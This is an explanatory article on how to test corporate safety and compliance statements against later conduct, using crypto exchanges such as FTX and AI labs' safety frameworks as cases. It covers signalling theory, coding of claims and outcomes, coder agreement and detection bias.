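# Checking corporate safety claims against later conduct: crypto exchanges and AI labs

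## What it means for a statement to predict conduct

Companies in risky businesses publish statements about how safe, honest or law-abiding they are. A crypto exchange tells customers that their money is safe, or an AI company tells the public that it will not release a dangerous model. Depositors, regulators and business customers have to decide how much to believe, and most of them cannot inspect the company's accounts or computers. Some well-known statements proved false. In November 2023, a New York jury convicted the founder of the exchange FTX of fraud, and Binance, the largest exchange, pleaded guilty to breaking US anti-money-laundering law. Companies have kept other promises, usually with much less publicity. It is easy to compare a statement with what the company later did, but harder to judge whether the statement could have helped readers predict what the company would do.

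### What exchanges and AI labs do and publish

A crypto exchange runs a market in digital currencies such as Bitcoin. Customers send it dollars or coins, and for a fee it matches their orders with those of other traders. Most large exchanges also take custody of customers' coins, holding them in digital wallets that the exchange controls. The balance on a customer's screen is only an entry in the exchange's records, so the customer cannot tell from it whether the coins are still there or the exchange has lent them out. In the United States and many other countries, exchanges must also guard against money laundering by verifying who their customers are, watching for and reporting suspicious transactions, and turning away people under sanctions. Their public assurances are mostly about keeping deposits safe and following these rules.

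An AI lab here means a company that trains large general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its main safety document is usually a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set threshold. One common threshold is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. A lab also publishes a system card with each major model, which reports the tests it ran and the safeguards it added.

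Labs also make joint pledges. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups these commitments under product safety, system security and public trust. According to METR, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since.

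### Accuracy, follow-through and prediction

People who compare corporate words with corporate deeds often run together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether the statement was true when the company made it. "We hold every customer's deposit in full" is a claim about the present, and that day's bank and wallet records show whether it is true. If it was true on Monday, it was still an accurate statement even if the exchange loses the deposits on Friday.

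A promise raises the different question of follow-through, or whether the company later did what it committed to do. Nobody can check on the day of publication whether a lab will hold back a model that crosses a threshold. No model may ever cross the threshold, or the company may rewrite the commitment before one does. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 into 2026, so anyone checking a release has to find out which version was in force that day. Sincerity does not settle whether a promise will be kept. A company can mean a promise and break it two years later under commercial pressure, or it can promise so little that it could hardly fail to deliver.

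A statement predicts conduct across companies if companies that make it, or make more statements of that kind, behave better than companies that do not. Testing this requires companies whose statements differ and a record of what each one did, including those that never made the news. Evidence about a single company is not enough. Proof that one exchange lied about its deposits, for example, does not show whether its honest rivals made different statements. If they made the same ones, the statements could not have helped a depositor choose between the exchanges, even if they later looked damning in court.

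### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists' standard account of when words carry information uses the concept of cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines it as talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoff and matters only because listeners respond to it. A company's public statement is cheap talk if making it would hurt the company no more when it is false than when it is true.

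Cheap talk can be informative, as an example from Farrell and Rabin shows. A firm, Rayco, wants to hire Sally, who knows her own ability. Rayco does not know it and puts the chance that she is able at one half. Rayco has a demanding job, which suits an able person, and an undemanding job, which suits a less able one. In the first version, Sally wants the job that suits her. If she is able, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the other job nothing; if she is less able, the demanding job is worth nothing and the other job 1. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can ask her and believe the answer.

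The paper then changes one payoff. Suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, so that a less able Sally would also get 2 from it. Sally will now claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim and has to rely on its initial guess. An able Sally in the demanding job is worth 1 to Rayco, a less able Sally in the undemanding job is worth 3, and a mismatch is worth nothing. If Rayco thinks the odds are even, the demanding job is worth 0.5 to it on average and the undemanding job 1.5, so it gives Sally the undemanding job even if she is able and her claim was true.

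An exchange that advertises safe custody is in much the same position as Sally in this second version. It wants customers to believe it is solvent whether or not it is, because that belief brings in deposits. A lab similarly gains when governments and corporate buyers think it is careful. The same reasoning suggests giving more weight to admissions than to assurances, since companies would rather not publish bad news about themselves, however much or little they have to hide.

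In a middle case, Sally may want Rayco to think her somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she gets a job she cannot do. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that rough statements can then be credible where precise ones cannot, and that the statements must become rougher as the temptation to exaggerate grows. Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests. So theory gives a reason to suspect that corporate safety statements are empty, but it cannot establish this without data.

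What would make a statement more informative is a cost that falls on those who make it falsely. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to make good on them. It describes four mechanisms:

- tying hands, where the sender makes a public commitment before an audience, such as a promise to test its models;
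- sunk costs, which the sender bears from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities;
- installment costs, which fall due later, such as sustained verification of an AI system;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can offset over time, such as investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

Expense alone does not make a signal informative. A crooked exchange pays the same as a sound one for an advertising campaign about safety, but it has far more to lose from letting an independent accountant go through its books, because of what the accountant will find. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing the thing it stands for.

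Public commitments do less well on this test than their place in the CSET list implies. A promise constrains a company only if others can tell when it is broken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict the company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its word. In a passage that METR reproduces, xAI outlines the thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. That wording doesn't constrain xAI, which could use all or none of them without contradicting it.

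### The likelihood ratio

How much a statement should change a reader's view of a company depends on how often sound and unsound companies make it. The likelihood ratio is the share of sound companies that make the statement divided by the share of unsound companies that do. A ratio of 1 means that both kinds of company make the statement equally often, so it doesn't help a reader judge whether a company is sound.

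Take an invented example with 1,000 exchanges, of which 200 will commit serious misconduct. The base rate of misconduct, the share of comparable companies that misbehave whatever they say, is then 20%. Suppose that 95% of the sound exchanges and 90% of the unsound ones claim to have strong compliance. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Of the 800 sound exchanges 760 make the claim, and of the 200 unsound ones 180 do. For an exchange that makes the claim, the risk of misconduct is therefore

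180 / (180 + 760) ≈ 19%.

The reader began at 20% and has moved by less than one percentage point.

Of the 940 exchanges that make the claim, 760 (81%) are honest, so someone who believed all of them would be right 81% of the time. That person would still be right 80% of the time if they ignored the claim and assumed that every exchange was sound. Believing the claim is usually accurate because most exchanges are sound, and the claim itself adds almost no information.

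In this example, a missing claim is stronger evidence of risk than a present claim is of safety. Only 60 exchanges do not make the claim, and 40 of them are sound and 20 unsound, so the risk among them is one in three. A missing claim will seldom be useful as a warning, though, because so few companies omit it.

If sound exchanges make the claim as often as before but only 10% of unsound ones dare to, the ratio rises to 9.5 and the risk for an exchange that makes the claim falls below 3%. The wording and the honest companies' behavior are the same, but the claim now works as a costly signal should, because most dishonest companies find it too risky to make.

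Ten statements, each with a ratio of 1.06, would lower a 20% risk estimate to about 13% if they were independent, but compliance statements rarely are. A company that publishes one usually publishes the whole set, often in wording close to its competitors', so the tenth statement adds little to the first.

### Enron's code of ethics

Enron, the Houston energy company, is a familiar example of a company that made good statements before behaving badly. Its *Code of Ethics* (2000) is a 64-page booklet with a foreword by the company's chairman, Kenneth Lay, about its reputation for fairness and honesty. Under the heading "Integrity", Enron promised, "When we say we will do something, we will do it". The code required honest, candid and fair relations with stockholders, among others. Employees had to sign and return a certificate of compliance, but the company reserved the right to "amend, alter,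 and terminate policies at any time".

Enron's shares peaked at $90.75 the month after the code appeared and had fallen to $0.67 by January 2002, according to CFA Institute's *The Enron Code of Ethics Handbook from July 2000* (2013). The company declared bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) that the board had knowingly allowed billions of dollars of off-the-books activity to make Enron's finances look better than they were. The board had also let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, run private funds called LJM that did business with Enron and profited at its expense. The directors agreed to waive the code of ethics for the first of these funds in June 1999, a year before the July 2000 edition, according to an investigation reported in HeraldNet's *Taking stock of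 Enron's board*. In 2006 a jury convicted Lay and his fellow chief executive Jeffrey Skilling of conspiracy and securities fraud, according to the Department of Justice.

Enron broke its promise of honesty to stockholders, but as evidence about whether such promises predict conduct, the case is much weaker than its fame suggests. Contreras, Dey and Hill (2020), in *"Tone at the Top" and the Communication of Corporate Values*, call Enron's code exemplary and observe that many firms in large frauds had strong codes. A great many firms that committed no fraud also had strong codes, and anyone who starts from the scandals selects on the outcome and leaves those firms out. A list of frauds at firms with strong codes therefore cannot show whether a strong code is a good or a bad sign.

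The same article's better argument is that codes are nearly universal. US stock exchanges require listed companies to adopt one, and securities rules require a public company without a code for its top financial officers to explain why. When almost every company has a code, the likelihood ratio for having one is close to 1. This holds even if codes do some good, because a measure that improves every company a little may still not help to tell the companies apart. Contreras and colleagues think the evidence suggests that codes help to deter misbehaviour, though not enough.

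### Who can compel the evidence

Outsiders know what Enron's directors approved because the Senate could subpoena documents. Its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations issued more than 50 subpoenas at the start of its inquiry and based its findings on over a million pages of subpoenaed documents. Prosecutors and regulators with the same kind of power have investigated crypto exchanges. They have obtained internal messages, account records and sworn testimony, which can be compared with what an exchange was telling its customers in the same week.

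Little of this exists for AI labs. General laws against deceiving customers and investors always applied to them, but most of their specific safety commitments were voluntary until 2026, and no authority was responsible for checking them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have also enacted oversight laws for the most powerful models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. For earlier years, outsiders must rely mainly on the labs' own publications, third-party tests, and what employees and journalists revealed.

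Comparing the two industries directly is risky because of detection bias. Investigators with subpoenas find misconduct that would otherwise go unnoticed, so exchanges could show more broken promises than labs even if both broke them equally often. The promises also differ. An exchange's assurance about deposits is true or false on the day it appears, while a lab's promise to hold back a dangerous model may not be tested until the lab has such a model, which could take years. A lab with no recorded breach may have kept its commitments, never had to act on them, or broken one where nobody could check.

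## Recording claims and establishing what the company did

To tell those cases apart, an outsider needs a written list of what the company said and a rule for comparing it with what the company did. The rule must be clear enough that a second person would reach the same result. General impressions are a poor substitute. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018) found that the governing parties had fully or partly fulfilled almost 80% of the 188 promises in Germany's 2013 coalition agreement, but fewer than 13% of eligible voters saw it that way.

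Researchers have worked out most of the method for checking claims by studying promises unrelated to safety. Political scientists check whether election pledges are kept. Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, took 1,000 claims from the filings companies make before first selling shares to the public and checked each against later filings.

### The claim record

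Each claim gets its own entry. The compiler copies the company's exact words, since a paraphrase can easily turn "we aim to" into "we will", and notes the speaker, date and audience. The audience matters because a chief executive who falsely says that customers' money is safe usually risks less when telling customers on social media than when telling a legislature under oath.

*Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014), a theoretical paper on how to describe promises formally, lists similar features and adds a period of validity, which is how long the promise holds. People recording claims can easily overlook it. An exchange that writes "we do not lend out customer deposits" may mean that day, or every day until it withdraws the statement, and whoever records the claim has to choose one reading.

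The entry also gives the claim's type, because the type determines what would show the claim to be false and when anyone can judge it. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Example | What would show it false | When to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | "We hold every customer's coins in full." | Wallet and bank records showing a shortfall that day | At once, given the records |
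| Practice | "We verify the identity of every customer." | Accounts that the exchange opened without checks | At any time while the statement stands |
| Threshold | "We will not release a high-risk model without these safeguards." | A release of such a model without them | When a model reaches the threshold |
| Dated promise | "We will publish a safety framework by June 30." | No framework by that date | July 1 |
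| Aspiration | "We strive to be the most trusted exchange." | Nothing | Never |

The compiler should fill in the third column before searching for evidence. If no obtainable evidence could show a claim to be false, the compiler should mark it untestable at this stage. A compiler who searches first may be tempted to call a claim untestable only because the search found nothing.

Researchers disagree about how to treat aspirational claims. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, studied 18,743 pledges from 12 countries and counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could test it, which excluded sentences such as "we support fair treatment for all". Kannan and colleagues kept such claims and classed 28% of their 1,000 claims as directly verifiable, 57% as verifiable only by inference from later evidence, and 15% as aspirational. The second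 approach is more useful for safety statements because readers will want to know if nobody can check most of a company's promises.

Each entry also needs a saved copy of the source and the date the compiler saved it. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar routine for listing news events. The system stores the access date and a short supporting quotation for each event, and records the announcement date separately from the event date. Keeping these dates separate also helps when checking corporate promises. If a company announces in September that it finished an audit in May, the compiler uses the May date to judge whether it met a June deadline for the audit and the September date to establish when outsiders could have known.

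*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* notes that companies often retire documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. Public archives such as the Wayback Machine keep copies of many pages, but at irregular intervals, so a missing copy does not prove that a company never made a statement. Suppose a copy from March contains a promise due in June, but the next copy, from August, does not. The archive cannot show whether the company withdrew the promise before the deadline or deleted it after missing the deadline, so the entry should give both dates and leave the question open.

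### Splitting sentences and closing the list

Companies often put several claims into one sentence. Imagine that an exchange's chief executive writes in January 2025: "We hold all customer assets one-to-one, we never lend them out, and from this year an independent accountant will report on our reserves every quarter." That sentence contains four claims:

1. The exchange holds assets equal to everything it owes its customers (present fact).
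2. It does not lend customer assets to anyone (practice).
3. A report on its reserves will appear every quarter from 2025 (dated promise).
4. The accountant who writes the reports will be independent of the exchange (practice).

Suppose that the reports all appear on time and come from an independent accountant, but the exchange quietly lends out a third of the deposits between reporting dates. A checker who treated the sentence as one claim would have to call it partly kept, which would hide that the exchange kept its promises about reporting but broke the one that protected depositors. For the same reason, Kannan and colleagues list merged claims among the errors that language models made when extracting claims. In more than half of the cases where their human annotators disagreed about a claim's category, one sentence contained several claims.

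A checker can split claims too finely. If each quarterly report became its own claim, three years of reports would produce twelve entries and outweigh the single entry about lending. A workable rule is to record one entry for each thing that could be false on its own and note the sentence it came from. Repetition can also distort the results, because a company could raise its score by repeating an easy promise in every document unless the checker counted the promise once. Kannan and colleagues' full collection of 5,066 claims contains only 4,029 distinct wordings.

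The compiler has to finish the list of claims before anyone looks up outcomes. Someone who knows that an exchange collapsed will search its blog for statements about the safety of funds and skip routine promises it may have kept, such as those about identity checks or security certificates. Hindsight also makes people read "Your funds are safe" as a precise claim about the exchange's accounts, when it sounded like a slogan while the exchange was solvent.

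One protection against bias is to decide in advance which documents and years to search, extract every claim in them, and do the same for comparable companies. If the outcome is famous, someone who does not know the case can extract the claims, or the compiler can first remove the company's name from the texts.

Claims need to be extracted this carefully because people agree less about what counts as a promise than about whether it was kept. Nine of the researchers working with Thomson and colleagues independently marked the pledges in one Canadian party manifesto, and pairs of them agreed on average 74% of the time. When seven researchers judged whether parties had fulfilled 40 pledges, pairs agreed 93% of the time. The seven would probably have agreed a little less if each had found their own evidence, instead of all using the material one researcher had gathered for each pledge.

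Language models do not yet solve this problem. Kannan and colleagues gave ten models complete filings and asked them to find the claims. Fewer than 18% of the passages each model picked out matched claims that human annotators had marked. Nine of the ten were worst at finding claims about organization and culture, the category that includes compliance and governance. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

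### What each kind of evidence can establish

Evidence can confirm or contradict a claim only if both concern the same thing. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes an automated checker that first compares the company, reporting period, definition and scope of a claim with those of the evidence, and does not treat a mismatch as a contradiction. For example, an exchange may run an American company and an offshore one with almost the same name, so proof that the offshore company lent out deposits in 2022 does not refute what the American one wrote in 2021. Similarly, an AI lab's test results for a preview model may not hold for the version it released.

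Once the evidence matches the claim, its strength depends largely on who has tested it. A guilty plea with an agreed statement of facts is among the best evidence an outsider can get, because the company has admitted specific acts. A conviction after trial is as strong on the offense charged, and it usually comes with public exhibits and testimony. But a jury normally returns only "guilty" or "not guilty" on each count, so a checker has to read the exhibits to learn which statements were false. Neither a plea nor a conviction covers conduct outside the charges, so a plea to money-laundering offenses does not show whether the company held its customers' deposits in full. An acquittal shows that prosecutors did not prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, but the company may still have broken its promise.

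A consent order contains the regulator's findings and the penalties and duties that the company accepts. Not every company admits the findings, so the checker should read the clause on admissions before relying on the rest. The duties are also new commitments with dates, so they belong on the list.

Settlements without any admission establish less. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, does not usually require admissions. The SEC acknowledges in its *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) that by settling, it gives up the chance to obtain findings of fact from a court. Such a settlement shows that the regulator thought it had a case and that the company preferred to settle, but it does not prove that the company did what the regulator alleged.

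From 1972 the SEC also refused to settle an action involving a sanction unless the defendant promised not to deny the allegations in public. It abolished that condition in May 2026 and will not enforce it in older settlements. Companies that settled before then may have stayed quiet only to honor the agreement, so their silence was not an admission. Because a company can now deny the allegations without risking that the SEC will reopen the case, its denial is weak evidence that they are false.

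A complaint that no court has tested sets out one side's case. It is still some evidence, because the SEC sues only after concluding that its investigation points to a violation, and the internal messages a complaint quotes may be stronger evidence than its conclusions. The SEC can also drop a case for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct. It sued the exchange Coinbase on June 6, 2023 for operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency, and announced the dismissal of the case on February 27, 2025, according to an enforcement database that holds NYU's *SEC Announces Dismissal of Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase* (2025). The SEC said the dismissal would help it reform its approach to crypto and did not rest "on any assessment of the merits". The case therefore shows neither that Coinbase broke the law nor that it complied. A tally of pending cases would have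 included Coinbase in 2024 but not in 2026, though its past conduct was the same, so a difference between years may reflect a change in the regulator rather than in the companies.

Leaked records may be the only evidence from inside a company that no authority has investigated. The checker has to consider whether they are authentic and what the leaker left out. A complete ledger is better evidence than one alarming message, and a leaked document that the company confirms as genuine can be stronger than a complaint. The weight of a press report depends on what the reporters saw, and ten outlets repeating one news agency's story count as one piece of evidence.

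*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* did not use leaks or press reports, partly so that each company would control its own score through what it published. This treats companies evenly, but a company that hides a breach scores as well as one that has none.

A company's own disclosures are good evidence of what it published and when, and they are generally more credible when they report bad news. They are much weaker evidence of actions that nobody else can see. Repeating a promise adds no evidence that the company kept it, so Kannan and colleagues told their models not to accept a repeated commitment as proof of implementation.

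Companies also choose which results to announce. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting carbon emissions expired in 2020. Twelve firms issued press releases about the result, and all twelve had met their targets. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure.

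The same study offers unusually good evidence on silence, because many firms kept reporting their emissions after they stopped reporting on their targets. The targets of 320 firms disappeared in this way. Among those with an absolute target, meaning a cut in total emissions, 63% would have missed it by the researchers' calculation. Of the 721 firms that did report an outcome, 12% had failed. The two figures cover slightly different kinds of target, but the gap is large enough to make silence after a deadline a bad sign. Silence does not prove that a particular firm missed its target, because more than a third of the silent firms with absolute targets would have met them, and some firms seem to have replaced the old target with a more ambitious one.

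Researchers have treated missing evidence in opposite ways. Kannan and colleagues' rules never allow it, on its own, to show that a company failed to deliver. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives a zero whenever its search finds no adequate public documentation. Both rules are defensible. A company that makes a public pledge can reasonably be asked for evidence that it followed through, but readers can easily take a zero to mean "broken" when it means "no public evidence". Missing evidence is enough to show a broken promise in only one situation, when the company promised to publish something by a certain date and a proper search shows that it did not.

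### From evidence to an outcome

The checker then assigns each claim on the list one of five outcomes. These outcomes are defined for commitments, but the checker can use the same evidence to code a claim of present fact as true, false or untestable.

- Kept: the company did what it said, within the scope and time it gave.
- Kept late: it did the same thing after the deadline. The entry should record how late, since a framework that arrives nine months late was no use to anyone deciding in the meantime.
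- Revised: it changed or withdrew the commitment before anyone could test it. The new version joins the list as a separate claim.
- Broken: adequate evidence shows that it did not do what it said, or did the opposite. A withdrawal after the deadline has passed belongs here.
- Untestable: no obtainable evidence could have shown the claim to be false.

Some claims cannot be judged yet, either because a promise is not due or because no model has reached the threshold that triggers a commitment. Others are testable in principle, but the search has not found enough evidence either way. Kannan and colleagues label both kinds "indeterminate", along with claims that nobody could assess, and recommend recording the reason. Otherwise, a reader cannot distinguish a promise due next year from one that nobody could assess.

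The five outcomes do not yet give a score. Suppose that a company made 20 commitments, all now due, and that it kept 8, kept 3 late, revised 4 and broke 2, while 3 were untestable. Its "kept" rate depends on what the checker counts:

| What counts as kept | What the checker leaves out | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Nothing | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| On time | Untestable | 8 of 17 | 47% |
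| On time or late | Nothing | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| On time or late | Untestable | 11 of 17 | 65% |
| On time or late | Untestable and revised | 11 of 13 | 85% |

A critic could report that the company kept 40% of its promises, and its press office could report 85%. Both figures would be arithmetically correct. The company could also point out that it broke only 2 of 20, or 10%.

The weakness of the 85% figure is that the company can raise it by withdrawing promises it is about to break. If it had withdrawn the two broken commitments a week before they fell due, they would have counted as revised, and the figure would have been 100% (11 of 11). The 65% rate would have stayed the same. Revised commitments therefore belong in the denominator if the rate is meant to show how far a reader could have relied on the original words. The entry can still note whether a revision weakened or strengthened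 the commitment. Untestable claims are better reported beside the rate than included in it, because counting them as failures confuses vagueness with dishonesty. Publishing all five counts lets readers calculate whichever rate they prefer.

Real data are just as sensitive to this choice. Kannan and colleagues coded 36.9% of their 1,000 claims as delivered, 29.6% as partly delivered, 3.1% as not delivered, 0.7% as reversed and 29.7% as indeterminate. Counting only full delivery gives a rate of 37%. Including partial delivery and dropping the indeterminate claims gives 665 of 703, or 95%. Neither rate describes companies in general, because the researchers chose filings that contained letters from founders or chief executives, which are full of aspirational language. Firms achieved 61% of all the emissions targets that Jiang and colleagues followed, but the rate rises to 88% if the silent firms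 are excluded.

The share of promises a company keeps also depends on how hard they were to keep. In Thomson and colleagues' data, parties in government at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges, but 89% of their pledges to leave something as it was. A company can look reliable by promising mainly to continue what it already does. To allow for this, a checker can mark each commitment that required a change and report the rate for those separately.

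### Agreement between two coders

Two people should code every claim independently, and the checker should publish how often they agreed. The raw percentage makes them look better than they are, because two people who assigned labels at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

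Suppose that two coders judge 50 claims, with "kept" and "not kept" as the only options. Both code 25 claims as kept and another 15 as not kept. They disagree on the remaining 10: the first coder alone chooses "kept" for five of them, and the second coder alone for the other five. They agree on 40 of 50 claims, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder has labeled 30 claims, or 60%, as kept. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "kept" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the claims and "not kept" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.52, so

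kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

By common convention this is moderate agreement, which is less impressive than 80% sounds.

The correction matters more when nearly all claims fall into one category. Suppose the coders again agree on 40 of 50 claims, but code all 40 as kept, with the same five disagreements each way. Each has now labeled 90% of the claims as kept, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11. They still agree 80% of the time, but they never agree that the company failed to keep a claim, so any conclusion about broken promises would rest on one person's opinion.

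*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports that its two scorers initially agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%, and calls this substantial agreement, but it gives no kappa. If each scorer awarded the point about half the time, which is roughly the rate in the final scores, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.51. Much of the initial disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the pledges and from differences in how much detail the companies published, so more careful scorers might not have agreed much more often.

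When coders disagree, they should work out why, rewrite the rule and apply it again to every company. They should still report how often they agreed in the first round. The White House study developed its criteria in this way as disagreements came up. However, the results may then influence how coders rewrite the rules. Testing the rules on a company outside the sample and freezing them before the real coding starts reduces this risk. An outside evaluator can similarly decide beforehand which responses from a company would count as adequate.

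Language models are not yet reliable enough to serve as a second coder. The models that Kannan and colleagues tested agreed with the human coding of whether companies had delivered on between 18% and 44% of the claims. Some models too often coded claims as delivered, while others too often judged the evidence insufficient. One model coded 37.1% of the claims as delivered, almost exactly the human share, but similar totals can hide disagreement about individual claims.

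### Asking the company

Before publishing, the checker should send the company the entries about it and ask for corrections. The company may know of a document the search missed, or be able to show that an event happened earlier than the press reported.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, did this for two sets of AI pledges. In December 2024 it wrote to the companies that had signed them, identified the evidence it already held and asked what each company had done about each numbered commitment. It gave them until January 16. (The letters called that day a Monday, although it was a Thursday, and the chip designer Arm had to write back to confirm the date.)

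Google addressed the White House commitments one by one, while Amazon (2025) replied on January 28 with a general statement. One commitment was to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model and that a thief could copy. Amazon's paragraph on security described the encryption of customers' data but did not mention the weights. The reply shows what Amazon chose to say when asked, but it is not evidence of whether Amazon kept that commitment.

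The coders should treat a company's reply like any other disclosure it makes. They may change the outcome if the reply points to a dated document. If it only restates the company's good intentions, they can publish it in full without changing the outcome. Failure to reply does not prove a breach.

Companies that admit their failures also need some protection. Only three of the 88 firms that missed their emissions targets received press coverage for doing so, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues worry that forthright firms may suffer more than those that hide their failures. A checker can offset this a little by recording whether the company disclosed the breach itself.

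### Detection bias and enforcement lag

Even perfect coding covers only conduct that somebody discovered. Suppose 30 companies in each of two groups of 100 commit an offense, and investigators find 80% of the offenders in the first group but only 40% in the second. The public record shows 24 offenders in the first group and 12 in the second, so the first looks twice as bad even though both had the same number of offenders. Databases of penalties, such as Violation Tracker, have the same bias because regulators can penalize only what someone has found.

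Most misconduct probably stays hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how much by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After Andersen collapsed, these companies came under extra scrutiny, which made frauds already under way likelier to come to light. If they were no more dishonest than other companies, comparing the frauds found in the two groups implies that investigators normally find at most about a third of frauds. The study also estimates that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, though it uses "fraud" loosely and includes some allegations. *The frequency of corporate misconduct* examined confidential records from several large multinational firms and found that public enforcement statistics significantly understate serious misconduct.

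Detection bias is most damaging when it depends on the statements themselves. *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* studied 53 countries as they began to require companies to report on environmental and social matters. After the rules took effect, outside monitors detected more misleading claims, mostly at large, visible firms and in countries with effective media and civil society. The paper attributes the increase to better visibility rather than worse behavior. Similarly, an AI lab that publishes precise commitments gives outsiders more to check than a vague competitor does, so it may have more recorded breaches even if it behaves better. A test of whether precise statements predict good conduct could then wrongly suggest that they predict bad conduct.

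Misconduct can also go undetected for years, as *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) observes with Volkswagen and Boeing among its examples. Suppose that 30% of companies are hiding an offense when they publish a statement, and that investigators uncover a tenth of the remaining hidden cases each year. After two years the record would show 5.7% of the companies as offenders, and after six years 14%. A group of companies that made its promises six years ago would therefore appear to have about two and a half times as many offenders as an identical group that made them two years ago. A fair comparison uses equal periods, for example by counting only offenses discovered within two years of each statement. This leaves out some evidence on companies with older statements, but without it AI labs would look better simply because most of their commitments are recent.

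Unequal detection is harder to correct, because nobody knows the true detection rates. If the checker knew them, they could divide each group's recorded offense rate by its detection rate. For example, recorded rates of 24% and 12%, with detection rates of 80% and 40%, both imply a true rate of 30%. Without known detection rates, the checker can use a plausible range to calculate how high or low each true rate might be. If investigators find between a third and all of the offenders in each group, the true rate is between 24% and 72% in the first group and between 12% and 36% in the second. These ranges overlap, so a twofold difference in recorded offenses does not establish which group behaved worse.

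## FTX: customer-protection statements against the trial record

FTX suits a claim-by-claim check because its collapse made much of its internal record public. Sam Bankman-Fried and two colleagues launched the exchange in May 2019, and by 2021 it handled about a tenth of the world's crypto trading. Bankman-Fried also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a firm that traded on FTX. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and found that more than $8 billion was missing.

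The most detailed public account of where the money went is the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. Three senior executives who had pleaded guilty, Gary Wang, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, confirmed the complaint's main points under oath at Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023.

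The name "FTX" covered several companies. FTX.com served customers outside the United States, and FTX US served Americans. The CFTC supervised FTX US Derivatives, a smaller business that the group bought in 2021.

| Claim | Where and when | Type | What the record shows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers keep title to their coins | FTX.com terms of service | Practice | Alameda used the coins | False |
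| FTX separates customer assets from its own | Senate testimony, February 2022 | Practice | Deposits sat in Alameda's bank accounts | False |
| The risk engine stops accounts from going net negative | House testimony, December 2021 | Practice | Alameda was exempt | False |
| All investors have equal access to the market | House testimony, December 2021 | Practice | Alameda's orders arrived faster | False |
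| Only a small share of coins is in online wallets | Senate testimony, February 2022 | Practice | Nearly all were in online wallets | False |
| The insurance fund is as large as the website shows | FTX website | Present fact | Software invented the changes in the figure | False |
| Federal deposit insurance covers stock accounts at FTX US | Tweet, July 2022 | Present fact | The insurance does not cover stocks | False |
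| FTX can cover all client holdings | Tweet, November 7, 2022 | Present fact | Billions of dollars were missing | False |
| FTX does not invest client assets | Tweet, November 7, 2022 | Practice | Alameda had invested them | False |
| FTX will keep processing withdrawals | Tweet, November 7, 2022 | Commitment | FTX stopped the next day | Broken |
| FTX will give 1% of net fee revenue to its foundation | Senate testimony, February 2022 | Commitment | Mixed accounts leave it unclear | Not established |
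| FTX US Derivatives has lost no customer funds | Senate testimony, February 2022 | Present fact | The CFTC believed it kept funds separate | True |
| FTX regularly buys and destroys its own FTT tokens | Weekly tweets | Practice | It spent a third of its trading revenue on this | True |

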